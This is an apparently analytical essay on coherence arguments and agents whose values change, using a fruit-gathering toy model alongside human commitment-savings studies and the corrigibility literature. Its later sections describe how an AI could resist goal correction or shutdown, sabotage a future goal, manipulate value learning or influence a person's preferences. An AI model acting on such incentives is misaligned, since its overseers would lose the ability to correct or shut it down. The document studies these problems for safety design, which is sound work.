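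In a comment on Grace's post, Ngo raised the deeper worry that we don't know what it means for a real system to have preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace's own tentative account, in a footnote, refers back to behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points run out, and we could prove theorems about the points, but those theorems wouldn't tell us what a healthy liver is. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that doctors would benefit enormously from a proof that they should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would help with that decision, but not with designing an artificial liver. He thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they use utility functions to work out how to design an AI.

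Shah and Grace both think that coherence arguments give an agent that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them. In Grace's terms, an agent weakly has goals if it is drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah doubts whether every intelligent system has goals even weakly, and he gave the language model GPT-3 as a questionable case. Grace then wrote a summary, which Shah said looked good. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

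### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there are any coherence theorems, by which he means theorems stating that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't qualify, because it doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating the axioms. Money pumps are supposed to show such a loss, but they rely on further assumptions.

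Thornley's main example is Completeness. Suppose an agent has ten apples and a coin, and has no preference between ten apples and ten pears, with or without the coin. It might swap its apples and coin for ten pears, then swap the pears for ten apples, losing the coin for nothing. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Since it turned down ten apples and a coin, it won't accept ten apples alone. Its preferences are still incomplete, so it has no utility function, but it doesn't follow a dominated strategy.

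Gustafsson replied that the agent has no reason to follow this rule. When it makes its second choice, the apples and coin are no longer on offer, and it doesn't prefer the pears to the apples alone. Thornley answered that he was asking what advanced AI systems will do, not what rationality requires of them. If a system can protect itself by following the rule, we can't assume that it will complete its preferences instead. This is a good answer to the prediction that AI systems will complete their preferences, but it doesn't settle whether a real system would do that or follow the rule.

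Other critics thought the dispute was partly about the word "theorem". One found Completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system without it. Another participant pointed out that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to fill every gap in its preferences, and that filling them carelessly could make its preferences circular.

Thornley's rule doesn't help the agent with the pear. On day 1, the agent turned down the option of keeping the pear all along, which is worth 3 by its day 2 values. Its remaining options on day 2 are swapping back (worth 1) and keeping the apple (worth −1). The rule forbids both because the agent prefers the option it turned down to either of them. The rule protects an agent whose preferences have gaps but stay the same, but it can leave an agent whose values have changed with no permitted option.

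### What training rewards

In a later comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that the objection overlooks how the argument is meant to apply in practice. In reinforcement learning, developers usually grade an AI on what it achieves, so training will select against a strategy that loses resources by trading in circles. Evolution has selected against such strategies in animals. Even if we describe a circular trader as having an enormous preference for histories full of circular trades, training would remove that preference.

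Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this adds a premise. The full argument is that the agent cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things, such as seizing resources. Shah's point, according to Byrnes, is that we can't leave out the first part. An agent might want only to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and it could satisfy that desire perfectly without being dangerous in this way.

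Byrnes thinks training on outcomes is a good reason to accept the first part, and he expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do and how training works, and it does not follow from the axioms. Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always been a broad term that covered arguments like Yudkowsky's. Even if so, the premise about outcomes still needs its own evidence.

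Byrnes imagined a class of teenagers trading pretend stocks who don't care about making pretend money, only about getting the prices to show their favourite numbers, such as 666. They would pass up easy profits all over the market. The reply was that they would soon run out of money, and that traders who wanted profits would then set the prices. That may well happen, but the teenagers would have lost only their influence on the market and would still not care about profits.

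Which preferences training removes depends on what developers grade. If they grade an agent on the fruit and coins it has at the end of day 2, training will discourage swapping the pear and swapping it back, because that costs two coins. This is true whether the agent made the swaps because its values changed or because it wanted something to paint. If they grade the paintings instead, training will encourage both swaps and may produce a time-indexed preference. Training also can't remove a preference that never affects the grade. A gatherer that likes to walk round the orchard clockwise will do just as well as one that doesn't care, if both directions are equally quick. So Yudkowsky's reply works against preferences for wasteful loops, but not against preferences over histories in general.

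Some conclusions of coherence arguments don't need the premise about outcomes. If the list of things an agent cares about is fixed, whatever they are, circular preferences among them can lead it to pay for trades that leave it where it started. An agent with conflicting preferences may also have a reason to settle the conflict, as Grace argues.

We do need the premise to conclude that the trip around San Francisco Bay was a waste of $150, or that a highly capable AI won't behave like the twitching robot. We also need it to conclude that an AI will gather resources or resist being switched off. That conclusion also requires the outcomes the AI cares about to be far enough in the future for resources or survival to help it achieve them.

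To conclude that an AI's goals will stop changing, we also have to assume that it cares now about what will happen after its values change, and that it can affect what happens then. Agent B meets the first condition, because on day 1 it wants apples on both days. But it doesn't meet the second as long as it can only gather fruit, because nothing it does on day 1 affects what it will gather on day 2.

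## How does an agent whose values will change act differently?

Agent A has a fixed preference, while agent B switches overnight from wanting only apples to wanting only pears. We can tell them apart by offering them something on day 1 that affects what happens on day 2. Agent B's response will depend on whether it foresees the switch (is sophisticated) or doesn't (is naive).

### A lock and an investment

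Suppose the agent can give up one apple on day 1 to force itself to gather apples on day 2. It would then gather nine apples on day 1 and ten on day 2.

Agent A refuses this lock because it values the result at 9 and apples followed by pears at 20. A naive agent B also refuses. It expects to gather apples on day 2 anyway, so the lock would reduce its total from 20 apples to 19. A sophisticated agent B accepts because it knows that without the lock it would gather pears on day 2 and end up with 10 apples instead of 19.

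Agent A and a naive agent B respond to the lock in the same way, but they invest differently. Suppose the agent can give up one apple on day 1 to double either the number of apples or the number of pears it could gather on day 2. Agent A picks pears, which gives it 9 apples and 20 pears. A naive agent B picks apples and expects to end up with 29. On day 2 it finds that it wants pears, gathers ten, and has wasted an apple. A sophisticated agent B declines to invest if no lock is available. It will gather pears on day 2 whichever fruit it doubles, and on day 1 it doesn't care about pears, so it would just lose an apple by investing.

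| | Offered the lock | Offered the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | refuses (9 against 20) | picks pears (29 against 20) |
| Agent B, naive | refuses (expects 19 against 20) | picks apples (expects 29 against 20) |
| Agent B, sophisticated | accepts (19 against 10) | declines (9 against 10) |

If both offers are available together, a sophisticated agent B takes both. It gives up two apples, doubles the apples, locks itself into gathering them, and ends up with 28.

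An agent may also be unsure whether its values will change. Suppose agent B thinks on day 1 that it will want pears tomorrow with probability q, and it maximises the expected number of apples. Without a lock, it expects

10 + 10(1 − q) = 20 − 10q

apples. With a lock that costs k apples, it gets 20 − k. It will therefore pay up to 10q apples for the lock, so its highest price tells us how likely it thinks the change is. For example, an agent that would pay up to three apples thinks there is a 30% chance that it will want pears. The investment in apples is worthwhile if q is below 0.9. An agent that thinks the change is as likely as not will therefore buy the one-apple lock if we offer it that, and double the apples if we offer it the investment instead.

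### Binding, saving and sabotage

More generally, an agent that foresees a change in its values, and cares now about what will happen afterwards, has a reason to limit its later choices. It may give up resources to bind itself, or use them up before its later self can spend them on something else. It may even sabotage its later self. Agent B could give up an apple to strip the blossom from the pear trees, if it expects to gather apples on day 2 when there are no pears. Agent A would never do this, because it already wants the pears and so saves for day 2 as willingly as it works on day 1.

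A naive agent prepares for a future in which it still has its present values, then abandons the preparations or gives something up to undo them. If agent B has doubled the apples and can switch the doubling to pears on day 2, it will give up as many as nine of the resulting twenty pears to make the switch.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. The painter that swapped a pear for an apple and back again paid to undo its own trade, yet got its best possible history. Someone whose tastes are about to change may still save for their later self if they want that self to have whatever it likes. An agent with a fixed preference may buy a lock to protect its plans from an outside threat, such as a person who wants to change its values.

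### Would agent A let someone replace its values?

Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any utility function will act as if it wants to keep it, though we might expect Agent A not to mind a change in its values, since it gathers apples one day and pears the next. KvmanThinking (2025) made much the same argument as Omohundro in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, part of a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether AI systems would keep their goals while improving themselves.

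Another participant, Charlie Steiner, objected that this isn't true of utility functions that depend on time. KvmanThinking replied that even if an agent's function assigns high utility to one thing at one time and to something else later, the agent would still not want to swap it for a function that assigns high utility to other things at those times. Steiner agreed.

For example, suppose someone plans to change agent A overnight so that it wants only apples. It would then gather apples on day 2. On day 1, agent A values that history at 10 rather than 20, so it would give up as many as nine apples to prevent the change. It would also buy a lock that forced it to gather pears.

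But agent A doesn't object to every change to its values. If someone turned it overnight into an agent that wants as many pears as possible, it would gather ten pears on day 2, which is what it wants now. Agent A is therefore indifferent to acquiring agent B's day 2 values. It has a reason to protect its utility function only if changing the function would change what it does.

Steiner also questioned whether this argument applies to humans and language models. We can fit a utility function over histories to anyone's behaviour, but humans and language models don't do irrational-seeming things because they are following such a function. The argument assumes that agent A really has a utility function and acts on it, so whether humans and language models would protect their values is a separate question.

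### Which utility function judges the future?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument. In its model, an agent chooses both an ordinary action and its next utility function at each step. Each utility function gives the history so far a score from 0 to 1. The scores depend on what has happened in the world, but not on how the agent has changed itself. Each step's score counts for less than the previous step's, by a constant factor γ.

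They define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and predicts its later actions as if changing itself would have no effect on them.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it takes into account how changing itself would affect its later actions.

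Suppose an agent that wants apples can take a free pill on the evening of day 1 that will make it want pears instead. On day 2 it can gather either 10 apples or 20 pears. A hedonistic agent takes the pill, because it will then get 20 of what it wants instead of 10. An ignorant agent expects to gather 10 apples either way, so it doesn't care whether it takes the pill. A realistic agent sees that the pill would leave it with no apples on day 2, and refuses.

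The hedonistic agent can do even better by giving itself a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. It then gets the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. If it is hedonistic, it sets the function to 1 and no longer has a reason to win. A realistic agent doesn't change the function, because its later self would then play worse chess.

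Ignorant agents are at risk for a different reason. They see no difference between changing themselves and staying the same, so they may change by accident, for example by damaging their own circuits.

For realistic agents, the paper proves that if the agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by that function. The agent could still change itself, for instance by making itself run faster or by making a harmless change like agent A's new love of pears. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so the agent might adopt a policy that would do badly in others.

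According to Everitt and colleagues, Omohundro's argument for goal preservation holds only if the agent can predict what changing itself would do and judges the future by its present utility function. An ignorant agent lacks this foresight, much like a naive agent B, and a hedonistic agent doesn't judge by its present utility function. A sophisticated agent B meets both conditions. But agents in the model change only when they choose to, whereas agent B's values change even if it doesn't choose to. So to keep its values, agent B has to buy a lock rather than just decline the change.

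Goal preservation can also be a problem for an agent's designers. If they gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it would try to stop learning.

### A fixed preference for changing

A hedonistic agent may change its utility function at every step. Yet one fixed preference over histories describes it, if histories include the changes. Let hₖ be everything that has happened in the world up to step k, and let uₖ₊₁ be the utility function that the agent adopts at that step. The agent maximises the expected value of

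U(h) = u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

where h is the complete history, including every utility function the agent has adopted. U itself never changes. At any later step, the earlier terms are the same for all the agent's remaining options, so it still ranks those options by U. It therefore has no conflict with its later self, and no reason to buy a lock against its own future choices.

An agent whose values will change may still protect itself from other people. Once the chess player has set its utility function to 1, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old one, because that would lower U. Even an agent that changes its values whenever doing so benefits it has a preference it would not want to lose.

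The hedonistic agent resembles the person who wants to have whatever they want at the time. Suppose its wants will shift from apples to pears overnight, and it values each day's harvest by what it wants that day. It then refuses the lock and doubles the pears, just as agent A does.

We could tell the hedonistic agent and Agent A apart with another pill. Suppose the trees will offer 20 apples or 10 pears on day 2, and the pill will make the agent want apples that day. The hedonistic agent takes the pill, since it can then satisfy 30 wants over the two days instead of 20. Agent A refuses, because gathering apples on day 2 would reduce its utility from 20 to 10.

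### Savings that people can't withdraw

Some people do give something up to bind themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They first asked 1,777 current or former customers whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then whether they would rather have 200 pesos in six months or the larger sum in seven. About 27% were less patient about the present than about the future, the kind of reversal that Strotz described.

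The bank then offered 710 of the customers a special savings account that blocked withdrawals, except in an emergency, until a date or a balance they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its main attraction was the restriction on withdrawals. Of those customers, 202 (28%) opened the special account.

Women whose answers showed this impatience about the present were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account, although the evidence was fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level). For men, the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. People whose answers reversed in the opposite direction were no more likely to want the account.

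Some people might have answered the survey as they did because they give fixed weights to particular calendar dates, and others because they doubted that they would receive the later payment. But neither group would have a reason to lock up their money. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that their results support either changing preferences or a fixed dislike of temptation, of the kind that Gul and Pesendorfer describe. We can't tell from the use of the lock which of these is right. Some customers may also have used it to keep money from their relatives rather than to limit their own future choices.

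After a year, the savings of people offered the account had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group. This was about 81% of what they had saved before. A third group was visited and encouraged to save, but not offered the account. On average, the savings of people offered the account did not grow significantly more than this group's, although they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings.

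When 110 of the accounts reached their chosen dates, the owners of 109 left the money in. If their preferences had reversed in the meantime, the reversal wasn't strong enough to make them withdraw it once they could.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

A later experiment suggests caution about treating every commitment as a sign of self-knowledge. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of an American gym. Participants could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a set number of times over the next four weeks. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

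The researchers also offered participants $80 to go to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts, and about half of the people who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. This is like an agent paying for one lock that forces it to gather apples and another that forces it to gather pears. Carrera and colleagues think that many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth. Showing participants their past attendance and telling them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go made them less likely to take a contract to go more often.

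A better test was to ask people how much they would pay to receive a reward for each visit. Suppose someone expects to go 8 times, and we raise the reward by a dollar per visit. If they are happy with how often they will go, this small increase is worth about $8 to them. If they would pay more than that, they must also value being motivated to go more often. By this measure, participants valued an additional future visit at $1.78 to $3.00 on average.

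The researchers then fitted a model in which people give extra weight to the present. On average, participants valued future benefits at 55% of what they would be worth immediately, but expected to value them at 84% in later decisions. They were therefore partly sophisticated, expecting a conflict with their future selves but underestimating it.

Partly sophisticated agents can end up worse off than naive ones. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their inconsistency but may harm those who understand it only partly.

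Suppose agent B expects to like pears only slightly more than apples on day 2. On day 1 it trades an apple for a weak lock, which it can break by giving up three pears. It expects the loss of three pears to be enough to keep it gathering apples. But on day 2 it cares only about pears, so it breaks the lock and ends up with 9 apples and 7 pears. Without the lock it would have had ten of each, which is better by its values on both days.

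Gym members who accepted contracts to exercise more had similar losses. According to the model, they were about $8 to $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed their targets and lost the $80.

### Predicting one's own values

The gym study measured how well people predict their behaviour. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson instead asked people about their values. They had 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rate the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some then gave the ratings they thought they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years.

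The researchers compared people of each age with people ten years older, so that the predictions and the memories covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. A study of 7,130 people found the same pattern for best friends and for favourite food, music, holidays and hobbies.

Another of their studies closely resembles the investment test. Among 170 adults, those who named their current favourite band would pay an average of $129 today to see it in ten years, while those who named their favourite band from ten years ago would pay $80 to see it in the coming week. The researchers concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now, just as a naive agent B spends an apple on doubling the wrong fruit.

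The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013) doubted the finding in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointing out that people know how their old favourite band turned out, but can still hope that their current favourite will make more good albums. The study also did not follow the same people over time, so the older group could have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had found that the remembered changes were about as large as the real changes in a separate study that followed people for about ten years, but this check covered personality, not values.

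Jarrett also noted that "no change" can be a sensible prediction for someone who expects to change. A person may expect security to matter either much more or much less to them in ten years. If they don't know which, their best guess is their current rating. This person isn't naive, and might well pay for protection against a change in either direction.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) surveyed the same people twice, with a year between surveys for 155 students and four months for 203 students who were about to graduate. Participants rated their values and personality both times, and the graduating students also took a short quiz. Across all these measures, people predicted much less change than occurred (a difference of 0.72 standard deviations), but only slightly less than they later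 remembered (0.18).

Some of the larger gap may be noise. If someone rates their values twice, months apart, the answers will differ a little even if nothing has changed, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People make a prediction in the same sitting as the rating they compare it with, so the predicted change doesn't include this noise. The smaller gap is probably a better guide to how far people's expectations differ from their experience.

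The study also found that people mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. Those whose personality ratings fell over the year had predicted, on average, that their ratings would rise. The pattern was similar for values, where the study counted giving a value more importance as an improvement.

The illusion may not extend to life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) studied 2,390 American adults over about 18 years in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* and found that 38% accurately predicted how much their satisfaction would change, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little. But a person can become more satisfied with life without changing values, so these results don't show whether people foresee changes in what they want.

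In the newest large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about. Data from 166,971 people showed that it changes about as much as income or life satisfaction, and often more. But the ratings were about the average person, and people may judge their own future differently, so this study doesn't settle the matter either.

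### What the function may depend on

The all-or-nothing function can make every choice in the lock and investment tests optimal, so the tests can be evidence against a fixed preference only if we restrict what the function may depend on.

Suppose the function may depend only on the fruit the agent gathers each day, and that an extra apple or pear always makes a history better. No such function fits an agent that buys the lock, because the agent could have gathered apples on both days without the lock and had one more apple. No such function fits a naive agent B that doubles the apples and then gathers ten pears either, because it could have gathered the same ten pears without giving up an apple.

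Declining the investment is weaker evidence, because an agent with a fixed preference would also decline if it valued an apple on day 1 more than ten extra pears on day 2.

If the function may also depend on whether the agent was free to choose, a fixed preference can fit the lock again. Imagine an agent that likes apples best on both days, but hates gathering them when it could be gathering ripe pears. Its ranking might be:

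19 apples, with the lock > 10 apples and 10 pears, without it > 20 apples, without it

This agent buys the lock, and would gather pears on day 2 if it couldn't buy the lock. A sophisticated agent B does the same, but this agent's preference never changes.

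## What happens when a change of goals is written into one utility function?

A designer who wants an agent to pursue one goal now and another later can either give the agent the first goal and replace it when the time comes, or write both goals into a single utility function that never changes. If the agent can influence when or whether the change happens, these two designs give it different reasons to act.

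### Choosing values that are easy to satisfy

In a forum discussion about moral progress, one participant described a very simple world with two variables. One of them, c, stands for the values people will hold, and x stands for everything else. The utility function is

U(c, x) = c × x.

The function never changes, but the best x depends on c. The agent wants x as high as possible if c is positive and as low as possible if c is negative.

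The participant admitted that this model behaves strangely, because it gives the agent a reason to pick values that suit the world as it is. Suppose x can be anything from −3 to 10. The agent can get 10 if c is 1, but at most −1 × −3 = 3 if c is −1. An agent that can influence people's values will therefore try to make c equal 1. It would do even better to make people care twice as strongly, since an x of 10 would then be worth 20.

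Agent A, which values apples on day 1 and pears on day 2, has no incentive of this kind, because the date determines which fruit it wants and it can't change the date. The incentive arises when the switch depends on something the agent can affect.

### A bell in the orchard

Suppose a designer wants a gatherer to pursue goal u, which is to gather apples, until a bell rings, and goal v, which is to gather pears, from then on. The bell may ring at dawn, before the day's work starts. The simplest fixed utility function for that day is:

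U(h) = u(h) if the bell doesn't ring, and U(h) = v(h) if it does.

If the agent can gather 10 apples or 3 pears, it gains 7 units of utility by preventing the bell from ringing, and it would give up as many as six apples to do that. If it could gather 15 pears instead of 3, it would gain 5 units by ringing the bell itself.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for an AI system with a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it will give up other things it values to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth too much, it will give up other things it values to get the button pressed, and might even do harm so that the programmers shut it down.

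Now suppose the designer gives the agent only goal u, and the bell triggers a program that replaces u with v. A naive agent doesn't foresee the replacement, so it has no reason to interfere with the bell. A sophisticated agent knows it would gather pears after the bell, and pears are worth nothing under u.

| | Could gather 3 pears | Could gather 15 pears |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed function | gains 7 by preventing the bell | gains 5 by causing the bell |
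| Goal replaced, naive | leaves the bell alone | leaves the bell alone |
| Goal replaced, sophisticated | gains 10 by preventing the bell | gains 10 by preventing the bell |

The sophisticated agent protects its goal, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument. The agent with the fixed function has no special attachment to apples and steers towards whichever goal would give it the higher score.

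### Paying the agent for the change

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a remedy in *Utility indifference* (2010), which is to make both possibilities worth the same to the agent. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies this to changes of goal. When the agent's goal changes from u to v, its utility becomes

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

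plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Here u→v means that the change goes through, and u→u means that it fails. The formula subtracts what the agent expects to get from its new goal and adds what it would have expected from the old one.

If the bell rings, the agent gets 3 − 3 + 10 = 10 with 3 pears and 15 − 15 + 10 = 10 with 15 pears. It also gets 10 if the bell stays silent, so it won't give up even one apple to influence the bell. After the bell has rung, the correction is a constant, so the agent still gathers as many pears as it can.

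A designer who knew both harvests in advance could add 7 points to every history in which the bell rings. But if the agent then found a ladder that let it gather 12 apples, it would again gain 2 points by muffling the bell. Armstrong's correction would rise from 7 to 9 to cancel that gain.

An earlier version of the formula didn't work. Armstrong's post *Proper value learning through indifference* begins with someone who gives £10 a day to one charity and thinks a second charity does a tenth as much good. This donor should be willing to switch to the second charity if somebody else gives £9 a day to the first. By the same reasoning, an agent that changes its goal should receive the difference in value between keeping the old goal and changing it, as measured by the old goal.

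But suppose the new goal is the old one with 10 subtracted from every score. The agent would behave as before, so it would receive no compensation, yet its score would fall by 10. It would therefore resist the change. If the new goal added 10 instead, the agent would give up as much as 10 to get it. The corrected formula removes both incentives by subtracting the expected value of the new goal.

### Acting as if the change will fail

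To define "the change fails", Armstrong has the signal pass through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it forever. Before the signal, the agent then behaves like one that pursues u and is certain that the device will block the signal, although its beliefs are accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017).

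Writing the change into one utility function can lead to strange choices. Suppose the gatherer can pick 4 apples before the bell, or wait and pick 6 afterwards. It knows that the bell will almost certainly ring and that it will then pick pears. It waits anyway, because its compensation depends on how many apples it would have had if the change had failed, and it ends up with no apples. A naive agent would also wait, but it wouldn't foresee the change as this agent does.

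The agent would also accept a bet, at any odds, that its goal will never change. A commenter pointed this out on a later post by Armstrong, *Double indifference is better indifference*.

### Can a utility function depend on the time?

Armstrong's formula seems to give the agent one utility function before the signal and another after it. In the same comments, a participant objected that a utility function assigns values to whole histories, so it cannot sensibly depend on the time step. The participant suggested treating u and v as sums of rewards over time. We can then add together the rewards for u before the change, the rewards for v after it, and the correction.

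On this reading, the time of the change is simply a fact about the history. Let T be the step at which the change happens in history h, and let h_T be everything up to that point. Then

U(h) = (u's rewards before T) + (v's rewards from T onwards) + K(h_T),

where

K(h_T) = E(later rewards for u | h_T, the change fails) − E(later rewards for v | h_T, the change goes through).

If the agent's goal never changes, U(h) is the total of u's rewards. Suppose instead that the agent gathers 10 apples on day 1, the bell rings at dawn on day 2, and it then gathers 3 pears. That history is worth 10 + 3 + (10 − 3) = 20. Two days of apples without the bell are also worth 20. U is the same on both days, and so is the agent's ranking of histories.

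The 2010 proposal already had this form. It gives each possible world a fixed value and calculates the correction by comparing worlds that have the same history up to the random event.

A compensated agent therefore has one fixed preference over histories and a reason to protect it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes how this incentive leads an agent with this kind of correction to avoid creating successors whose reward functions would make them act differently. Our gatherer will let the bell change its goal from apples to pears, but will resist a programmer who tries to rewrite U in a way that would change what it does.

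Another problem is how to calculate the expectations. If the agent uses its own estimates at the time the bell rings, it can gain by making those estimates wrong. By convincing itself that it could have gathered 20 apples, it would raise its correction from 7 to 17. Armstrong notes that the agent will also need these estimates to guide its later choices, so it won't ruin them completely, but it may still distort them.

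*Double indifference is better indifference* therefore adds a second correction, which cancels the extra compensation the agent would get by changing its estimates. Fixing the probabilities in K from the start would also remove the incentive, but a real agent could only approximate them.

### Burning the pear trees

Soares and colleagues show that a compensated agent has no reason to preserve its ability to pursue the second goal. Suppose our gatherer could get one extra apple by burning down all the pear trees before dawn. If the bell rings, it will then have no pears, but the correction makes up for the loss:

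- Keep the trees: 3 − 3 + 10 = 10
- Burn the trees: 0 − 0 + 11 = 11

The agent burns the trees, and would do so even if they could produce a thousand pears. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes software to control the machines on a building site. It would make no effort to ensure the machines stop when somebody presses its shutdown button, even if its shutdown goal heavily penalised leaving them running.

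Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this. That seems right, since if the agent cared about the pears before the bell rang, it would have a reason to care whether the bell rings. But this willingness to sacrifice makes compensation a poor way to prepare an agent for a new goal.

Soares and colleagues also describe an incentive to "manage the news". In their version, the agent's compensation is whatever it would expect to get if nobody pressed the button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation after tails. It builds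 the arm because it then gets 10 either way.

The random device removes this incentive. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent is compensated with what it would have got if the device had then blocked the signal. The coin would still have landed tails, so the compensation is 0. Building the arm is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a similar problem and seemed satisfied once Armstrong distinguished pressing the button from the change going through.

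However, the device doesn't help the pear trees. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), indifference methods don't ensure that an agent is honest or that the systems it builds will also accept shutdown.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that can refuse any change of goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the action's value under its original goal, calculated as if the agent refused all changes, plus a small bonus, δ, if it actually accepts them. The agent chooses each action to maximize only that step's reward.

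Suppose the bell is certain to ring unless the gatherer gives up one apple to muffle it:

| | Value by the original goal | Hudson's reward |
|---|---|---|
| gather, refuse the change | 10 | 10 |
| gather, accept the change | 0 | 10 + δ |
| muffle the bell, refuse the change | 9 | 9 |
| muffle the bell, accept the change | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent now does best by gathering apples and accepting the change. Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation. Until somebody requests a change, the new agent achieves the original goal as well as the old agent would have. This part of the proof assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal. Muffling the bell must also have some downside for the agent, which would otherwise have no reason not to do it.

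Armstrong's agent cares about whole histories and receives compensation for the change. Hudson's agent has no stake in later steps, so a change of goal can't threaten its interests. But it might still burn the pear trees, because its reward for each action is calculated as if it will go on gathering apples. Hudson extends the method by penalising a known list of actions that would create other systems that resist change.

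*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that a designer remove every incentive to cause the signal, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down. It requires only that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

### Avoiding the question

A designer may also want an agent to learn what its goal should be. The danger is that the agent will manipulate the process that determines its values, which Armstrong calls "motivated value selection".

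Armstrong's example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, but the same numbers work for fruit. Suppose a gatherer thinks its designer is equally likely to want apples or pears. It can gather one apple or three pears, and it can ask the designer first. Its utility function is

U(w) = P(apples are right | w) × apples(w) + P(pears are right | w) × pears(w),

where w is a complete possible world, including anything the designer says. Like c times x, this is one fixed function in which future values are a variable.

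If the agent doesn't ask, it gathers three pears, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, and both answers are equally likely, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the designer will say "apples", asking is worth only 1, so it avoids the question and gathers pears. If it predicted the same answer but could gather three apples or one pear, asking would be worth 3, and it would give something up to hear the answer.

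To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action can change the agent's expected view of which goal is right. If C(u) means that u is the correct goal, then for every action a and every fact h,

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

The left side is the expected value of the agent's later probability. An agent that knows it will be told "apples" must therefore already believe that apples are right. One apple is then worth 1 and three pears are worth 0, so the agent gains nothing by not asking.

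The condition has to hold given every fact, not just overall. Suppose the agent will soon find out whether apples or pears are scarce, and can then gather three of the plentiful fruit or one of the scarce fruit. It expects to get 1.5 of the right fruit, but if the designer told it that the scarce fruit is the right one, it would expect only 1. It would therefore rather not be told, even though the news leaves apples and pears equally likely to be right.

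Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and offered compensation as a rougher alternative.

### When the changing values belong to a person

In the c times x model, c stood for people's values, not the agent's. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that serve people whose preferences can change. Its model has five parts: the states of the world, the person's possible cognitive states, the AI's actions, a rule for how actions change both kinds of state, and a reward function for each cognitive state. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

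In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to each step in which the AI does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him the theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 and 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| | AI does nothing | AI always shows him conspiracy theories |
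|---|---|---|
| Judged by natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Judged by influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Judged by Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

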